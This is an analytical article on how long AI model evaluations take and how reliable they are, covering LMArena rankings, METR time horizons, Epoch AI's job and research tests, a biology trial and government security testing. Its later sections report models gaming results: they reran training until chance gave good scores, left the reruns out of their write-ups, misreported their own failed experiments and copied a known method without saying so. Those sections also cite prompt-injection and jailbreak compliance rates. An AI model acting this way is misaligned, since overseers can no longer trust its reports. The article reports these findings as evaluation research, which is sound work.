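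In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to appeal to voters. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the votes, promised a rating for the public version and announced stricter rules.

On 22 November 2026, the released Maverick was in 260th place. Most of the models above it were newer, but two older ones, GPT-4o from May 2024 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also ranked higher. In a table of delays, Maverick's second place would look like one of the fastest independent results of that year, although Meta never released the version that earned it to the public.

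### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing distorted the whole leaderboard. They disclosed that some of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They also sampled live match-ups from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased model variants from Meta and ten from Google.

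Private testing lets a developer publish only its best variant's score, much as it can show only its best benchmarks in a launch table. Suppose a developer enters 50 equally good variants and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the highest of the 50 will typically be about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points for the same numbers and noted that it shrinks as new votes come in.

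Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, though their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That objection to the figures is fair, but real variants do differ, and a developer who tries 27 can pick the one that voters like most. This gain doesn't fade with new votes. Arena sees the gain as a benefit because developers find their best model, but a developer who enters only one version doesn't get it.

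The researchers also tried it themselves, entering the same small Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena pointed out that chance ordinarily produces a difference of that size, since the intervals are about ±20. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. That gap is just big enough to be statistically significant.

Unequal exposure affects the delay more. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of match-ups, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. A model with ten times the exposure reaches a given confidence interval width in a tenth of the time. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

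Exposure in the arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment didn't measure gains in the arena itself. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena, so some gain in the arena is likely.

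Arena also denied that its policy was secret. Its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use them. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the group that started the arena, allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard. This kept models that the public could not use out of the ranking, but it also hid the weaker variants' scores.

Arena has since begun publishing a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, though Arena had officially retired only 47. A developer who makes a model available on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena has not adopted the two proposals that would have limited private testing most, a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap on how many variants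 a developer can test at once (three, for example). Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, and the results of those they never release stay private.

### What votes measure and what they miss

Votes measure which answers people like when they ask their own questions. This is useful to a company choosing a model for a chat service, and fixed benchmarks can't easily measure it. But arena rankings can differ a lot from benchmark rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on its release day, yet five days later the text arena had no OpenAI model in its top fifteen. In the web-development arena, Astra was fifth. One of the critics quoted by The Decoder found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower in the arena.

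A single rating also hides differences between kinds of users and models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues this from Arena votes sorted by language and type of task. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested whether one score per model is enough to predict the votes, and found that it is not when models give similar answers. New models are often closely related to others on the leaderboard, so a small gap between two versions from the same developer deserves extra caution.

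Ratings are also purely relative. If voters think both answers are bad, neither model gains on the other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that votes rating both answers as bad had become more common. Changes in prompts, models and interface couldn't explain the whole rise, and the paper attributed the rest to voters' higher standards. An arena rating would not show these higher standards, because it can stay the same while users become less satisfied with every model.

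Most users also can't check everything they vote on. Someone who asks for a medical explanation or a long program may not notice an error, and will then choose the answer that looks more convincing. Correcting ratings for length and formatting doesn't fix votes for a short, plain answer that is wrong. A hospital's security staff would also learn little from millions of such votes about whether a new model can break into their systems, since hardly any voters ask it to try.

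## Task-horizon measurements

METR's tests come closer to measuring what a hospital's security staff would want to know, because the model has to finish whole tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR summarizes the results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete half the time. For models from 2025 and early 2026, METR published this figure between zero and eleven weeks after release. The best models then became too capable for the tasks to measure, and METR's log has no new horizon between 8 May and 20 November 2026.

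### From task results to a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate. The time the model takes doesn't affect the task's length, and the model is usually several times faster than a person.

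METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's human time in minutes and p is the model's probability of completing it. The left side is the log odds of success, which are zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off, since each doubling of the task's length lowers the log odds by β. Setting p to one half gives

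50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

If a model's results give α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives it a 92% chance of completing an eight-minute task and a 14% chance of completing a seventeen-hour one. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be 26 minutes for this model.

Task length explains only part of a model's success. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, so a more precise horizon estimate requires more tasks.

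A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and software can score them. METR compares them to work that a new employee could do without knowing the project. One of the method's main developers at METR points out that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

### Why a one-day run takes one to two weeks

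METR's staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves. If the model isn't public yet, they also have to arrange access controls and debug an API that may work in unfamiliar ways. For a model with downloadable weights, they need a company that serves it reliably and, because most of the tasks are secret, keeps no data.

The evaluators next do elicitation on a small development set of tasks. They choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe or the developers' own Claude Code and Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. This can take a long time because each failure might come from the model or from the setup.

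The model gets six independent runs at each task in the test set, with a limit on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its software breaks or a task needs fixing.

Staff next check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people reading the transcripts flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

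The last step is the analysis. METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each sample. Reproducing the full analysis for all models takes about 300,000 logistic fits, which a computer can do quickly.

Since the runs account for only about one day of METR's one to two weeks, faster computers would help very little.

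### Delays for 18 models

METR logs the date it adds each task-horizon measurement. The table compares those dates with the release dates of models that came out in January 2025 or later.

| Model | Release | METR's horizon | Delay in days | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 March 2025 | 23 | – |
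| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Likely |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Likely |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 | Likely |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 0 | Confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 | Likely |
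| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Confirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | – |
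| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Limited preview, announced 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 from the announcement | Limited preview |

The median delay for the 18 released models is 14 days, and the range is 0 to 77 days. Both figures exclude Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

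The older dates are approximate. METR opened the page with the log in February 2026, so it must have compiled the earlier entries from other records. The GPT-5 entry is dated one day before OpenAI released the model, which the table treats as a delay of zero. The log has no entries for Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, although METR had measured both. The log's date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 4 April, but METR published a horizon of about 50 minutes for it on 19 March.

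Early access accounts for the shortest delays. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) confirms that METR tested GPT-5 before its release, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Another five models have delays of no more than a day. The testing process takes at least a week, so METR probably had early access to these models too, unless the log's dates are wrong.

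For the other eleven models, the median delay is 25 days. The comparison is partly circular, because for five models the short delay is the only evidence of early access. But even the shortest delay among the eleven, for Grok 4, was 11 days, about as long as METR estimates the work takes.

METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the day the model was released, but it had tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. The report estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the trend.

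Testing time alone can't explain the longest delays. Google released Gemini 3 Pro one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR published Gemini 3 Pro's horizon eleven weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. METR was replacing its set of tasks at the time. It introduced the new set on 29 January 2026 and published horizons for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week, so it may well have held those results back until the new tasks were ready.

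METR also has too few staff to test every model, and it prioritizes those whose results will be used in a risk assessment. Including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which still had no time-horizon measurement, would raise the median delay only from 14 to 15 days.

### How far a published horizon can move

METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The method's developer, quoted earlier, wrote for METR that they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. This one extended much further upwards because the model failed too few of the long tasks for METR to locate its limit.

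In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or made cheating easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table shows five of them, with horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
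|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed, but the upper end of its interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, five months after its release. Both new figures lie inside the old intervals, as expected. Only GPT-4's new figure falls outside its old interval.

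Progress looked faster after the repeat measurements because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR could repeat the measurement for only some of the 33 models it had measured earlier, partly because some were no longer available to the public. If METR doesn't measure a model's horizon while the model is in service, it may be impossible to measure later.

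METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the British government's Inspect. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks using both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed statistically significant differences in their task scores. The 42-minute gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be chance variation between measurements.

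METR first published a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. The blogger akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, compared this with GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours and took the jump as a sign of a technical breakthrough at Anthropic. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from choosing extreme values. Two days later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. The interval is too wide to support conclusions about Anthropic's methods.

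The choice of curve affects the estimates more than that mistake did. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve and raise the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

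The task-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours on day 15 after release and about 12 hours by day 28. METR's paper on modelling appeared on day 43, and a 35% cut would lower the 12-hour estimate to about eight. The table's 15-day delay is correct, but readers had to wait another month to learn how uncertain the first result was.

### When the tasks run out

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. METR had no task over 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, was more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

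METR's *Progress Report December–February* (2026) described the suite introduced at the end of January as already "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after introducing the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

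A horizon estimate based on only five tasks can change greatly with one or two results. Suppose a model attempts five 16-hour tasks and the slope β is again 0.6. Its estimated horizon is 10 hours if it completes two of them, 26 hours if it completes three, and 79 hours if it completes four. METR's fit is more stable because it also uses all the shorter tasks, but the published interval for Claude Mythos Preview is almost as wide as this range.

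A result of "at least 16 hours" is still useful to someone watching for danger, because it shows that the model can do long pieces of work. It doesn't help compare the strongest models, since a model with a horizon of 20 hours would look much the same as one with a horizon of 200. It also can't show whether progress is speeding up.

Over the next 28 weeks, METR added no new task horizons, the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. During that time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and other models became available to the public. Other testers could still publish benchmark scores and arena ratings for them.

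METR kept testing models by other means. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. The observations dated from 23 September, so they were 47 days old when published. Anthropic had the chance to edit the text before METR approved it. A judgment like this can show that a model has improved, but it doesn't place the model on a common scale with earlier ones.

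Other testers also lacked tasks hard enough to measure a new model precisely. *Think Fast* is a suite for measuring what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the suite, so its horizon could only be placed between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the team had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

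### The November 2026 suite

METR's new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Press reports treated them as the successor to the old chart. The new suite, TH2, includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would be roughly 40 hours, much longer than any task in the old suite. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

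The task-horizon measurement for GPT-6 Astra appeared 77 days after the model's release, three days after OpenAI released a successor. The delay for Gemini 3 Pro was also 77 days. Any measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken at least 134 days to appear, and any for Claude Fable 5 at least 164.

These delays have a different cause from those in the table. A model released while the suite still works needs a week or two of testing, plus a wait for METR's staff to become free. After May 2026, METR could have tested a new model in the usual time, even with early access, and still not had a result it was confident in.

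New tasks are slow to make, especially long ones. Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of expert work, and some of the people may fail the task. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and used estimates for the rest. In the new suite, most of the human times are estimates.

The new tasks must also be long enough to test the models available when the suite is finished. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about three and a half times in 28 weeks. A suite that takes 28 weeks to build therefore needs tasks at least that many times longer than the best model's horizon when work begins, or it will be out of date when it is finished. Doubling the length of the longest tasks beyond that would keep the suite current for less than four more months.

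A horizon of one work week on METR's tasks also doesn't mean a model can do a week of ordinary work. The investor Ramez Naam estimated 80% horizons on real work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal reports that Naam got about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. METR has so far added only a few tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them.

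### Two reanalyses of METR's data

METR publishes its data, so outsiders can check its statistics. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether each doubling of a task's length raises its difficulty for a model by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the models that tried it.

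The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on tasks they had held back, their own predicted the results better on all twelve of their measures.

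The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moved some of their estimates outside METR's confidence intervals. It changes less for the models now awaiting results. More important for those models, nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten out or rise steeply there, and the new suite extends into that range.

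The second reanalysis came out on 29 November. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in the January suite could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

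Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR averages only the successful times. METR reasonably leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all horizons too long by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. The trend is much more reliable than any single model's horizon, so a late result for one model has little effect on estimates of how fast AI is improving. The delay matters more to someone deciding what to do about that model, though even a prompt result would have given them a wide range for its horizon.

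An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest experts, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the rest. Using estimated task times could also distort the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern when most of the longer tasks in the old suite lacked human timings, and even more of the tasks in the new suite rely on estimates.

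## Expert-graded tests, government evaluations and trials with people

METR's horizon tasks work because software can tell success from failure, but many questions about a new model can't be checked this way. Only someone who commissions reports can judge whether a report is good enough to send to a client, and learning whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory requires a trial with beginners doing laboratory work. Tests like these took from about a day to more than eight months to appear.

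### What software can't grade

A program can't check whether a chart is clear or whether a research idea deserves a month of work. Language models can grade some of this, and the AI Security Institute uses them as graders for open-ended questions. Experts write down what a good answer should contain, and the institute calibrates the graders against human experts' scores. This works best when a good answer divides into separate points. Language models are less reliable at judging overall quality. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test of models on its own work, Hong found that the models rated their own output above better work by people.

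The way developers train models makes this gap more serious. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models therefore get the most practice at work that benchmarks can score, so a high benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well they do other work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this argument about benchmarks of AI research.

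METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at predicting what an adversary would do.

### Where the extra time goes

Testers first have to find experts, or volunteers for a trial, and agree on what counts as good work. Then someone has to read the results. If six models each do eleven tasks, and two experts each spend an hour on every piece of work, the grading takes 132 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. Analysis can also take longer because graders disagree and samples are small.

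The AI Security Institute has described three levels of testing. A worrying or surprising result at one level leads to tests at the next.

| Level | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some testing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive testing by experts, sometimes trials with people | Several weeks |

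If a model goes through all three levels in turn and the last takes four weeks, the whole process takes six to eight weeks. If poor elicitation causes the automated tests at the first level to miss an ability, the experts may never look for it. The institute calls the risk of such misses an open scientific question. Experts usually try each scenario only once, so chance affects their findings more than it affects a benchmark score.

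Testers may need the developer's approval before they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information that Anthropic had the right to redact. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers got the conclusions within weeks but can't check most of the reasoning.

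A single expert can publish an assessment much faster. Mollick (2026) published *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on 9 November, the day of Claude Fable 5.2's public launch, having already used the model for some time. He judged it close to human experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer, but well behind them in some important areas. His assessment is useful on the first day, but it is one person's impression, based on tasks he chose himself.

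### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has its staff judge whether models could do their jobs. The researcher Anson Ho began with his own tasks in February 2026, and the AI agents he tested failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that this kind of subjective testing should be used more because benchmarks repeatedly have the same limitations.

Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. By 23 October it had tested six models on eleven of them, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the verdict "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. The delay was therefore at most 49 days for GPT-6 Astra, counting from 4 September, when OpenAI opened it to subscribers a day after announcing it. It was at most 52 days for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026).

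Graders scored each piece of work by the share of requirements it met, using those Epoch AI sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put the models two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece.

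GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person had to read the results because software that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed the work.

Hong published a second round of tests on Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. It came out within about a day of GPT-6.2 Astra's release and eight or nine days after Fable 5.2's. The tasks and grading rules already existed, and Epoch AI probably had early access. Hand grading can therefore be almost as fast as an automated benchmark once the preparation is done.

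GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this round, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

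Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average score and makes the models' failure look more complete than it is. The graders could also be strict because they are judging their own possible replacements.

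Another test of professional work produced a different ranking. Kan and colleagues, who ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, worked with 14 specialised data providers to build tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading. Epoch AI's tasks come from a small research organisation. Both rankings may be right, so a company choosing a model would do best to look at the tasks closest to its own work.

### Inventing a training method

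Epoch AI's test of AI research took longer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access. The models had to invent a post-training technique, meaning a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In simplified form, the score is

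share of the human gain = (new method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

where each term is a test result and the baseline is a strong older method. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times and left out improvements that didn't count, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

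Both models had reported better results than this. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good one, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten identical runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a useless method can easily look like a small advance. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result by hand.

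Epoch AI published the full report on 7 October, 120 days after Fable 5's release and 90 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers had released newer models by then, so Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Both newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, which suggests that carrying out a known idea is also hard for them.

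The delay thus damaged the test. The test can measure invention only in models whose training data ends before the paper appeared, so every new generation of models needs a new paper. Tests that use unpublished research avoid this problem. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on research questions whose answers weren't public, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Three research problems are very few, and a model that fails on them might succeed on others.

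### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November, in which Kinniment and colleagues published the new horizons, also included tasks that need judgment. In one, a model designs a new test for AI systems and METR's researchers grade the design. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

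METR still found progress, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. METR's researchers design tests professionally, so they should recognise a good one, but verbal grades are much harder to turn into a trend than task lengths. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

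METR had seen signs of the same weakness four months before Epoch AI measured it. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model of the same class. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

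METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for the evaluation it published on 1 September. It again included an open-ended research task and a test of reasoning about concepts, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Testers can try only a few tasks of their own in so little time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

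Biology benchmarks test whether a model can answer laboratory questions, but not whether a beginner could use the answers with real cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models.

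Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this could also be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Five people finished without AI, so about 13 would have had to finish with it for a simple test to find a significant difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A dramatic benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

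The results came out about eight months after the trial began, and participants were in the laboratory for less than half of that time. Testers can't speed up a trial with people by renting more computers, and they can't easily repeat it for each new model. By February 2026, the public could use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which nobody in the trial had tried.

### Hacking tests and government reports

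Government testers have been much faster on hacking, where software can confirm a successful attack. The AI Security Institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced it. The institute's hardest completed test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, about a week after GPT-5.5's release, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten.

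These are some of the most useful early results for a hospital's security staff, because they show that publicly available models could carry out a long attack without help. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected hospital.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview between 55 and 84 days after the announcement. It usefully distinguished the ability to exploit software flaws from the ability to find them, which news about the model had conflated. Epoch found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model had improved at finding them in practice. A review like this can begin only after others have published evidence.

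The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took longer to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 40 days after the release of DeepSeek V3.1, 125 days after R1-0528 and 253 days after the original R1. All three have downloadable weights, so the center didn't have to wait for DeepSeek's permission.

The center's evaluation found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones, as public benchmarks had already suggested. Its security tests added to what those benchmarks had shown. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center belongs to a government that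 wants American AI companies to win, so its choice of comparisons deserves a close look. Outsiders can check the results by running the same models.

### How much the slower tests changed the picture

Automated scores were a good guide to some of these results and a poor guide to others.

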